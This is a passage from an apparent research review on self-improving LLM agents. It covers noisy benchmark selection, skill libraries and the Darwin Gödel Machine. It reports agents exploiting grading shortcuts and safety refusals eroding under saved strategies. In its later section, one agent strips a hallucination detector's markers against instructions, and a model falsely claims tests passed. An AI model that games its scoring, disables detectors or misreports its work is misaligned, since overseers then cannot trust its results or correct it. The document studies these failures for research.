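Suppose every rewrite makes the agent worse by 1 point. In each round, the agent measures both versions afresh, with a noise of 4.5 points per measurement, and keeps the rewrite if it scores higher. The difference between the two scores has a noise of 6.4 points, so the rewrite scores higher 44% of the time. When it does, it appears to gain 4.7 points on average. After ten rounds, the agent has lost 4.4 points on average, while the gains recorded in its log add up to about 21 points.

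In practice, agents often reuse the same test questions and keep the current version's old score, which can stop the decline. A version that scored well by luck then sets a standard that later versions can't meet. Zeng and colleagues saw ordinary skills reach scores such as 80% by luck, after which improvement stalled within four rounds. The agent therefore avoids many bad changes but may also reject good ones.

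Hu and Tang measured how much the final score overstates accuracy, in a study whose design and hypotheses they fixed in advance. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused test questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256.

### Why published rankings disagree

The same noise affects comparisons between methods. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. None of these results came with an estimate of variance. On Terminal-Bench, a single run of a method, tested once, typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.4 points, a researcher would need about

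2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23

runs of each method. A table with one run per method would name the best of the four prompt, skill and note methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess.

Some newer work does report how much scores vary between runs. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.98 points over three runs, each with three test attempts per task. A *harness* is the code and instructions that connect a model to its tools.

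### Notes that nobody tests

An agent that keeps every note avoids selecting on a noisy score, but early luck can still affect everything it does later. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank and an older method, Agent Workflow Memory, three times each on web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent that kept no notes. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, compared with 4.4 without notes.

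The order of the tasks mattered too. On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, though so small a difference could easily be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lost 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easy tasks, so the agent's first notes come mostly from successes. In real use, people are unlikely to send an agent their easy requests first.

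For example, when a map website was slow to load, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over a sphere's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a note. The earlier the agent saved the note in a run, the more often it later used the formula instead of the website's route planner. Other bad notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use.

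Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing model the grading criteria, the website's error messages and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. This recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. With both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than without notes.

### Large gains from grading shortcuts

Some methods report gains of 10 to 40 points, far more than noise would produce. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on 12 benchmarks and found that most came from *grading shortcuts*, ways to raise the score without doing the task better.

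In SpreadsheetBench, for instance, where the agent edits spreadsheets, the grader released with one method read cells without calculating their formulas, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. An agent passed if it wrote the answer as a plain number but failed if it wrote a correct formula.

For each benchmark, the researchers looked for the instruction most likely to explain the gain and added it, as a single short rule, to the original agent. Among the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, this one addition recovered a median of 90% of the gain. They then repaired the grading where they had found a shortcut and scored the same skills and prompts again. The median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. The results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, include several clear examples:

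| Benchmark | Original agent | Improved agent | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired grading | Improved, repaired grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| DocVQA (reading documents) | 61.0 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| HotpotQA (finding facts) | 40.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 77.0 | 82.8 |
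| LiveMathematicianBench | 29.0 | 56.1 | 28.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |

On AIME, the model could already solve most of the problems, but the grader accepted only a bare whole number. On LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of 177 multiple-choice questions let the model answer that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This was the right answer all 85 times. The model mostly did not follow a single sentence telling it to choose this answer, but it did follow the evolved skill, which gave a reason and repeated the instruction just before the final answer.

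SpreadsheetBench also shows why selection finds shortcuts more easily than real improvements. Under the faulty grader, writing plain numbers raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this shortcut. Under the repaired grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points, because the repair relied on a spreadsheet program that couldn't evaluate some formulas. But 6 points is only two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection, about the size of the noise. Only 2 of the 12 skills and prompts evolved with the repaired grader kept the practice.

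Some gains were real. On HotpotQA, 5 to 8 points remained after the repair because the agent had become better at finding the right articles. Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut on four of the 12 benchmarks, so the 0.8-point median excludes the gains on those four. One of them was ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, where two methods that rewrite harness code gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and changing only this setting gained 29 points in one run. Like the shortcuts, this single change helped on most tasks at once, so even a noisy test could detect it.

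### Acceptance tests

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The agent tries the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version for each remaining question. If the new version is the one that succeeded, it wins and the stake is multiplied by 1.5. Otherwise, the stake is halved. The agent accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the new version is no better, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues.

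ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen models while a separate language model proposed changes to their prompts. In one experiment, one large improvement was available among many useless changes. The usual rule of keeping anything that scored higher accepted about three changes per run, of which 30–42% brought no improvement on a separate test. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer test attempts. In a second experiment, no large improvement was available. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were useless or harmful, while PACE accepted almost no changes. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the usual rule and stayed level under PACE.

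The drawback of a strict test is that it misses small improvements. When the available gain was about 18 points instead of more than 50, PACE captured 14 while the usual rule captured all 18.

Hu and Tang found this drawback to be much greater in ordinary use. With 16 test questions, a similar paired test accepted only two changes in eight runs on one task, while the usual rule accepted 22. Some of the changes the usual rule accepted were harmful, but several others were large improvements, so it finished 7.4 points ahead. With a bigger model, the difference was 12.3 points. Two less strict rules also failed to beat the usual one over whole runs. PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate separately, but this limit no longer strictly holds if the agent first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the test questions to write new candidates.

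*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a paired test of changes to skills. The test also caps the share of previously solved tasks that a change may break. In one setting, the usual rule accepted changes that broke 36.5% of those tasks, compared with none under SAGE. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.73 points on average.

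It is hard to know how much of that gain is real improvement. Wang and colleagues give one score per setting, with no measure of the spread between runs. Their largest gains are on LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA, two of the benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues found grading shortcuts. A test that detects large effects more reliably would also be more likely to keep a skill that exploits such a shortcut.

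### More testing and finer checks

Repeating the tests reduces the noise. Averaging 16 attempts per task divides the noise variance by 16. In the earlier example with 18 tasks, this would raise reliability from about 0.02 to 0.21. Zeng and colleagues tried this averaging with SkillOpt-Lite over 16 runs. The average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. Each decision also required 16 times as many attempts.

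Hu and Tang found that raising the number of test questions from 16 to 256 added 10.5 points to one model's real gain on question classification and 6.4 points to a larger model's, but had no clear effect on school mathematics. When GEPA ran on a fixed budget, the larger test set didn't increase the real gain, because testing used most of the budget and GEPA wrote far fewer prompts.

Hu and Tang recommend checking whether an agent has improved at all by testing its first and latest versions on questions it has never used for selection. With 64 questions, the estimated improvement was right on average, but single estimates were typically off by about 6 points.

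Another approach is to measure the agent's behaviour as well as its final result. Zeng and colleagues measured, among other things, the share of an agent's checking commands whose error messages it could see. The noise variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of pass-or-fail results. They also found that one method made the agent run a check after editing a file 8.7 points more often, although its success rate didn't detectably change. Selecting on behaviour is therefore risky, because an agent could favour skills that make it check more without solving more tasks.

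HarnessLens, the method in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), uses behavioural evidence to decide which harness changes to accept. It had the best or equal-best result in 8 of 12 combinations of harness and benchmark, with the smallest budget of the methods compared. But when Zeng and colleagues re-ran it, it returned its starting harness unchanged in 47 of 71 runs. To recover good edits from a rejected revision, *EVISKILL* (2026) retests each edit on the behaviour it targets and provisionally keeps those that pass.

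### How far the finding extends

Zeng and colleagues tested the choice between individual skills only on Terminal-Bench, and every model they used had fixed weights. Other researchers also disagree about the main obstacle. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) argues that it is diagnosing failures, and that more testing helps only if the model can propose good changes. Hu and Tang's finding that most later rewrites do harm gives this view some support.

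Both explanations are consistent with the reliability formula, since reliability can rise because better proposals increase the true variance or because better tests reduce the noise. If the true standard deviation in the first example were 5 points instead of 1, reliability would be 0.55, and a measured lead of 9 points would imply an expected true lead of about 5.

Results on harnesses also vary. *Evo-Bench* (2026) found that two models' scores rose steadily as the time allowed for improving the harness increased from 24 to 48 hours. But in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), the improved and original harnesses were statistically tied on ALFWorld at equal budget, with success rates of 65.7% and 64.2%.

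Gains do seem to accumulate in *program evolution*, where a language model rewrites the program that solves a task instead of the instructions an agent follows. Zeng and colleagues cite steady progress on code for graphics chips, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and Atari games. If a program gets the same score every time it runs, the noise variance is zero and the reliability is 1, so the system can keep an improvement of a tenth of a point and build on it. They think this may explain the difference, but they didn't test it.

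An exact score can still measure the wrong thing, as running time did for EURISKO's LISP functions.

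## Skill libraries: credit by use, and faults that are inherited

An exact score for the whole agent does not identify which skills contributed to it. Testing a skill library before and after a change shows whether the change helped, but not which of several hundred older skills to keep. To decide that, many agents in 2026 rely on records of which skills the model chose and how the attempts that included them turned out.

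### Deleting what the agent doesn't choose

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for retaining skills within one agent. The agent attempted the same task 50 or 100 times, either building an entry for a past machine-learning competition or writing fast code for graphics chips. After each attempt, a language model could save lessons as skills. Before the next attempt, it chose skills from the library by their titles, descriptions and stated conditions of use. The deletion rule removed any skill the model had passed over five times in a row.

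Pruning improved results by 4.1% on average over a library that kept every skill, and it did better in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, pruning left 31 skills at the end of a competition instead of 312. An unpruned library improved results by 2.1% over having no skills.

It is less clear whether the rule picked the right skills to delete. Tam and colleagues did not compare it with deleting the same number of skills at random, so the gain may come from having a shorter list to choose from. They also do not report how much results varied between runs, and all six comparisons for each rule use the same six baseline results.

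The rule favours skills that the model chooses often, whatever their effect. If a skill solves a rare problem and is chosen at random in a tenth of attempts, the rule will delete it after about seven attempts on average, whereas a skill chosen in half of all attempts will last about 62. GPT-6 Sol chose only 0.5 to 0.6 skills per attempt, so on average it could keep at most three that were more than five attempts old. Bad deletions did little harm in these experiments because every task began with an empty library. They would do more harm to an agent that carries its skills from task to task.

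Tam and colleagues also tried merging similar skills, which gained 2.2%. Merging can damage a skill, and this loss belongs to the transmission term. In one competition, a skill recorded that a particular line of code needed one more closing parenthesis. After three merges, only general advice about balancing brackets remained. The same error returned at attempt 79, and at attempt 80 the agent retrieved the merged skill, left the line unchanged and failed again.

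### Credit for being present

A third rule promoted successful skills to permanent instructions and gained 3.0%. To qualify, a skill had to be present in at least one attempt that set a new best score. This is a weak test because about 10% of attempts after the first tenth of a run set a new best, so a useless skill that the agent chose 20 times would have an 88% chance of passing. The rule is stricter than this calculation suggests, since a language model also had to nominate the skill.

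*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for presence on a finer scale. Its agent retrieves up to three skills per task and keeps two numbers for each skill. *Utility* is a running average of the rewards on tasks that retrieved the skill. *Confidence* rises or falls by one with each vote from a language model that reviews the attempts. A skill's retrieval score is 60% utility and 40% relevance to the task.

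A skill can have high utility just because it is used on easy tasks. Suppose the agent solves 90% of one kind of task with or without skill X, while skill Y raises its success on a harder kind from 10% to 40%. X will have a utility of 0.9 and Y 0.4, although X contributes nothing. If both are candidates for the same task, Y needs a relevance score 0.75 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, to rank above X. SELM reduces this problem by limiting the candidates to general skills and those from the task's own category, but tasks within a category also differ in difficulty.

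The three skills retrieved together also get the same reward, so a useless one can get credit for what the other two achieved. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work had identified such misplaced credit among memories as an inherent flaw.

SELM retires a skill when its utility falls below 0.05 or its confidence falls to zero. The utility threshold removes only skills that almost always fail, so a skill that lowered success from 60% to 45% would settle at a utility of about 0.45 and stay in the library. In the one run that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, votes caused all three retirements. SELM puts a retired skill's name on a blocked list, called the graveyard, but the same advice can return under another name.

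Hu and colleagues tested these parts by removing them one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.5% |
| No graveyard | 50.4% |
| Utility ignored in retrieval | 49.2% |
| No utility scores | 46.3% |
| No skills at all | 44.3% |
| No test of the whole library before accepting changes | 42.5% |

These are single scores on one benchmark, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Still, they suggest that crediting skills for being present is better than giving no credit, since utility scores added about ten points. Removing the test of the whole library lowered the score most. The agent then did slightly worse than with no skills, even though votes, utility scores and retirement were still operating.

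An agent could instead credit only the skills it cites as helpful. Skills that were merely present in the prompt would then get no credit, but the score would depend on the agent's own account of its work. A skill containing an instruction to cite it would gain credit much as H59 did in EURISKO, by adding its own name.

### Credit from flow

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives credit from training. It trains a supervising model to produce different sequences of actions in proportion to the reward each earns, so the model keeps several good strategies instead of settling on one. Training also assigns each point in an attempt a *flow*, which the method ties to the rewards that attempts earn. The method measures a step's importance by the change in flow from one step to the next.

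SkillFlow scores a skill by adding up the flow at every point where an attempt called that skill, then averaging over the attempts that used it. It prunes skills whose log score stays below the library's average.

This formula still gives skills some credit for being used. The flow at a given point reflects every step before it, so a useless skill gets credit for a good decision if the agent usually calls it afterwards. The formula also adds up all the calls within an attempt, so a skill called three times at the same flow scores three times as high as one called once. Zhang and colleagues report that SkillFlow outperformed other systems on 14 datasets, but comparing whole systems can't show whether its pruning rule removed the right skills.

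### Difference rewards

An agent can instead try to score each component by its contribution, g. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed one such score, the *difference reward*, for systems of many learners. It is the whole system's result with the component minus the result without it, so it equals g if the result measures the designer's goal.

Suppose an agent solves 60 tasks with all three of its tools. The table gives the number of successes in which each tool appeared, and the number of tasks the agent solves when that tool is missing:

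| Tool | Successes with the tool present | Tasks solved without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | +20 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 62 | −2 |

The tools rank B, C, A by use and A, B, C by difference reward. C might waste time that the agent needs for two other tasks. If the agent had to drop one tool, it would drop A based on use and solve 40 tasks, or drop C based on the difference reward and solve 62.

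In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues argue that an agent should judge a saved change by whether it helps on later tasks, not by the outcome of the task that produced it, because a successful repair can leave behind a lesson that is too general and a failed one can yield a correct diagnosis. They recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the earlier one, under the same conditions and on tasks not used in the update.

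### Duplicates and the Shapley value

The difference reward undervalues components that can replace one another, since duplicates each score zero. If two tools can each handle the same 20 tasks, an agent that deletes every tool with a score of zero will delete both and lose all 20.

The *Shapley value*, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this result. A tool's value is the amount it adds when the tools are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In each of the two orders here, the first tool adds 20 and the second adds nothing, so each tool has a value of (20 + 0)/2 = 10. The values always add up to the whole set's gain over having no tools.

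But the Shapley value doesn't measure how much the agent will lose by deleting a tool. Suppose the 20 tasks instead require both tools together. The tool that arrives first now adds nothing and the other adds 20, so each again has a value of 10. Yet the agent would lose all 20 tasks by deleting either tool, when it would have lost none by deleting one of the duplicates. The difference reward is correct for both of these single deletions. It goes wrong with duplicates when the agent deletes both after one round of measurements. If the agent deletes one duplicate and measures again, the other will score 20 and be kept.

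The number of test batches required limits both methods. With 30 skills, the maximum in SELM, difference rewards take 31 batches. Exact Shapley values would take one batch for every possible subset of skills, or about 1.07 billion. Averaging over 100 random orders would take roughly 3,000 batches but introduce some sampling error.

Noise is the other limit. If the agent with tools A, B and C attempted 100 tasks and luck on each were independent, its total would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 tasks, and the difference between two such totals would have one of about 6.9. A's lead of 20 would be clear, but nobody could tell B's 0 from C's −2. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to 1 task per 100 would take 48 repetitions of both batches.

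Using the same tasks with and without the tool makes the comparison less noisy, because hard tasks lower both totals. If σ² is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task, the difference between the two results has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, 12 repetitions would be enough. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of matching to train competing models that hide or detect security flaws in code. Scoring each model against others that had faced the same scenario, rather than different scenarios, improved the detectors' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

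### Relevant skills that do harm

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, tested real skills by running Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two benchmarks and changing only the skill. The comparison run had either no skill or another skill on the same subject. After they discarded doubtful and duplicate cases, 307 remained in which a skill apparently did harm. In 125 of these, the agent failed a task that it passed in the comparison run. In the other 182, it passed both times, but with the skill it used more text and took more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled.

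Only 2 of the 125 failures came from applying a skill to the wrong kind of task. In 86, a skill on the right subject led the agent to get a required part of the work wrong, leave it out, or run out of time or budget. For example, one task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided net exports by GDP but did not multiply by 100.

An agent that chooses skills by relevance would keep choosing most of these skills, so the deletion rule, which counts use, would keep them. Any rule that credits a skill for being present in a successful run would even count the 182 wasteful runs in the skills' favour.

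The study shows how skills do harm, but not how often, because Dong and colleagues searched for harmful cases. Each comparison also rests on single runs, so some of the failures they attributed to a skill after inspection may have been chance. People had selected or published these skills, whereas the agents in this section write their own.

### Faults that outlive the skill

When an agent writes its own skills, a faulty one can influence others before anyone notices it. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, had an agent attempt 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, three times each, in five rounds. After each round, a language model turned the attempts into new skills, with the existing library in its prompt. One version of the agent kept every skill. The other put each new skill through a series of checks:

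| Round | Success, keeping everything | Skills | Success, with checks | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46%. The version that kept everything rose 16 points above that, then lost most of the gain.

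Shang and colleagues next tried to repair the library from round 5. Deleting eight skills they identified as harmful raised success from 50.0% to 51.7%. Also deleting the skills descended from those eight raised it to 56.7%, still short of the peak of 62.3%. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, had given rise to two more, on merging and rebasing. After the original was deleted, both descendants remained and the agent still failed 4 of 7 Git tasks.

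Counting copies by name would miss this kind of inheritance. The Git skill had no copies left after it was deleted, but its fault survived in two skills with other names. To apply the Price equation, a designer would have to count derived skills as altered copies, which requires the agent to record which skills were in the prompt when it wrote each new one. Shang and colleagues note that existing libraries keep no such record.

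The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but thin. The 95% intervals around each round's score are about 30 points wide, and the recovery of 1.7 points amounts to two or three attempts out of 150. Five scores from one run can easily rise and fall by luck, so Shang and colleagues claim too much when they argue that the shape of the two curves matters more than any single round and that 50 tasks could not produce the contrast by chance. They also didn't try deleting an equal number of unrelated skills, so part of the further 5-point recovery may come from having a smaller library.

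The agent had learned its skills from these same 50 tasks. On 200 single-command tasks from another benchmark, it solved 57.5% with the three hand-written skills, 65.5% with the 179 learned skills and 69.0% with the 37 that had passed the checks. The supposedly contaminated library of 179 skills therefore still gave an improvement of 8 percentage points over the hand-written skills on those tasks.

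Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but this is true only of trying to repair the library by deleting skills. The model's weights never changed, so a saved copy of the library from round 3 would restore the agent to its peak. SELM keeps the best library it has found for this reason. Restoring a copy discards everything learned since, including good skills, and the designer first has to notice the decline.

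Their own remedy is to test skills before they can influence others. One check runs the agent on 14 separate tasks with and without the new skill, and rejects the skill if the success rate falls. Another starts with an empty working library, repeatedly adds whichever skill most improves the library's overall result, and stops when no remaining skill improves it. This excludes duplicates, because the second of two equivalent skills adds nothing once the first is in. But it would also reject two skills that only work together, since neither helps alone.

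Removing the with-and-without check lowered the final score from 72% to 62%, and removing the joint selection lowered it to 64%. These were the two largest losses from removing any check, which fits the case for difference rewards. But with only 14 tasks, one task changes the result by 7 points, so many of the individual decisions must have been close to guesses.

### Losing refusals

A skill can also change behaviour that nobody is scoring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term *misevolution* for an agent changing itself in ways that lead to unintended and harmful results. They had a coding agent work through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them.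 The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

This comparison directly measures lost safety behaviour in an agent whose weights stayed fixed, but it doesn't show that selection removed anything. The tendency to refuse was part of the model and didn't compete for a place in memory. The saved strategies apparently overrode it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of filling the prompt with any text about coding.

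Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to selection by score. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the record in more than 60% of cases, choosing actions that had scored well but went against the interests of the user or the business. In one illustration, a customer-service agent offers refunds nobody asked for because past refunds earned good ratings. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the experiment shows how readily models follow a misleading record but gives little evidence of how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

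They report that agents created and reused tools with security weaknesses in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These figures measure how often agents produce or accept unsafe components, not how long those components survive compared with safe ones.

### Can selection remove safety tools?

In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that selection systematically eliminates safety tools. They argue that a tool for checking inputs, filtering outputs or verifying permissions takes time and sometimes blocks an action that would have completed the task, so faster tools without such checks will replace it, even with no attacker, unless the score includes safety.

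The reasoning is sound if those conditions hold, but the survey offers no measurement of safety tools disappearing. The tool experiments it cites, by Shao and colleagues, tested something else. In its own case study, all 40 attacks planted in Hermes, an open-source agent framework, persisted. This shows that harmful material can be hard to remove, but it doesn't show that protective tools get lost.

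Dong and colleagues provide some support for the premise that checking uses significant resources. Excessive testing and verification was the most common cause of waste in their study, at 67 of the 182 cases. A rule that penalised time would select against the skills that cause it. The checks in those cases were unnecessary for the task, but a record of time and successes doesn't show how they differ from a check that prevents a rare disaster.

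A difference reward wouldn't necessarily save such a tool. Suppose a permission check stops the agent from completing 2 tasks in every 100 and prevents one leak of private data in every 1,000. If the score counts only completed tasks, the check's difference reward is −2 per 100 tasks, which favours deleting it. If the designer considers a leak as bad as 50 failed tasks, the check prevents harm equivalent to 5 failed tasks per 100 on average, so its net contribution is +3. Even if the score included leaks, testing would probably not reveal this benefit, because a batch of 100 tasks without the check has a 90% chance of containing no leak.

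A designer can avoid the problem by keeping protective checks out of the library, much as Lenat kept EURISKO's rules from changing its meta-level. In Tam and colleagues' tests on code for graphics chips, the evaluation software rejected programs that tampered with the timer or reused the reference answer. The agent could therefore prune its skills without affecting these checks.

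## Coding agents that rewrite themselves: high scores and productive descendants

A skill library adds to what an agent reads but leaves the software around the language model as the designer wrote it. Some coding agents also rewrite that software, including their tools, their prompts and the order of their steps. Each rewrite makes a new version of the whole agent. A system that stores these versions, tests them and chooses which to develop further selects between agents, much as a Pittsburgh system selects between whole rule sets.

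In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal self-rewriting agent, the *Gödel machine*. It rewrites any part of its code as soon as it finds a proof that the change will raise its expected success. Such proofs are impractical for an agent built on a language model, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

### An archive of agents

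The first agent in their system (the Darwin machine, for short) was deliberately simple. It had a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from its archive. A second model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the resulting child on programming tasks. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. On one benchmark, 51.3% of children met this condition.

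Since the archive keeps every working agent, an agent's fitness in a round is 1 plus the number of working children it produces. That depends mainly on how often the system picks it as a parent. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all agents. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. After ten working children, the better agent's weight falls to 0.045, and the system is slightly more likely to pick the worse one.

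### The gains of 2025

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the Darwin machine's best agent solved 50.0% of its test tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. Their success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

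Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system did worse when it always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent than when it spread its choices across the archive. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on that benchmark are larger than the usual variation between runs.

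### Which edits mattered

These comparisons change the search procedure, so they don't show which of the agents' edits helped. A child inherits all of its parent's code, so a useless tool will spread if the agent containing it has many descendants. This is hitchhiking, and it is hard to avoid here because each child has only one parent. A good edit stays with the others in its lineage unless a later edit happens to remove one of them. Inversions similarly keep the t haplotype together in mice.

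The 24th agent in the SWE-bench run replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one that swaps a single piece of text for another, and makes no change if the text is missing or occurs more than once. Zhang and colleagues call this a key innovation because many later improvements built on it. The change plausibly improved scores, since rewriting a long file to change one line invites mistakes. But a large number of descendants is weak evidence that any particular edit helped. A direct test would restore the old editing tool in the final agent and measure any drop in its score.

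The final agent's ancestry also includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the lineage at round 4. Zhang and colleagues see these agents as stepping stones, but luck may partly explain their lower scores. If an agent that can solve 40% of tasks is tested on 60 of them, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

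Moving an evolved agent to another model or benchmark tests all its edits together. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the first agent's share. The agent from the Polyglot run improved much less on the first agent when both used a different model. Scores on Polyglot rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as further evidence of general improvement, but each gain is only about three tasks out of 225. Many of that agent's edits may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model used in the Polyglot run.

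### The agent that removed the detector's markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude's tool use. When the record of earlier work grew very long, the model sometimes wrote an invented tool call as ordinary text, followed by an invented result. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the agent's code wrote special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented calls. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

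The experiment ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the output. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two edits. It had changed the format of the record and removed the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model still invented tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them. Selecting the highest scorer would have favoured this agent over the one that had made real progress.

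The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They report that such cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code, but give no figures. Hiding the code did not prevent cheating because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. As with H59 in EURISKO, the records used for scoring needed protection as well as the scoring formula.

The comments in the changed code describe a move to a "structured format", so the edit may have been ordinary tidying that happened to disable the detector. Selection by score would favour the edit either way. This is one agent in one run, so it shows that a self-rewriting agent can defeat its detector but not how often that will happen.

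### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine picks parents largely by their own scores, which assumes that an agent good at programming is also good at improving its own program. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, while a weaker one may start a lineage that overtakes it.

Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks and its children average 55%, while agent B solves 50% and its children average 58%. The system makes two children and, for simplicity, discards the parents. If it picks A twice, the selection term in the Price equation is +5 points and the transmission term is −5, so the average stays at 55%. If it picks B twice, the selection term is −5 and the transmission term is +8, so the average rises to 58%. A score that measures only the parents will favour A because it leaves out transmission.

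The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word *clade* for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's *clade metaproductivity*, or CMP, as the expected performance of the agent that the system would finally choose from its clade when the search ends. If the system can identify the best agent, this is

CMP(a) = E[highest U in a's clade at the end of the search]

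where U is the share of tasks an agent solves. The value depends on the rest of the archive and on how the system will choose parents from then on. It counts fitness over a lineage instead of a single round, much as Altenberg rated a block of code by its effect on programs that had yet to include it.

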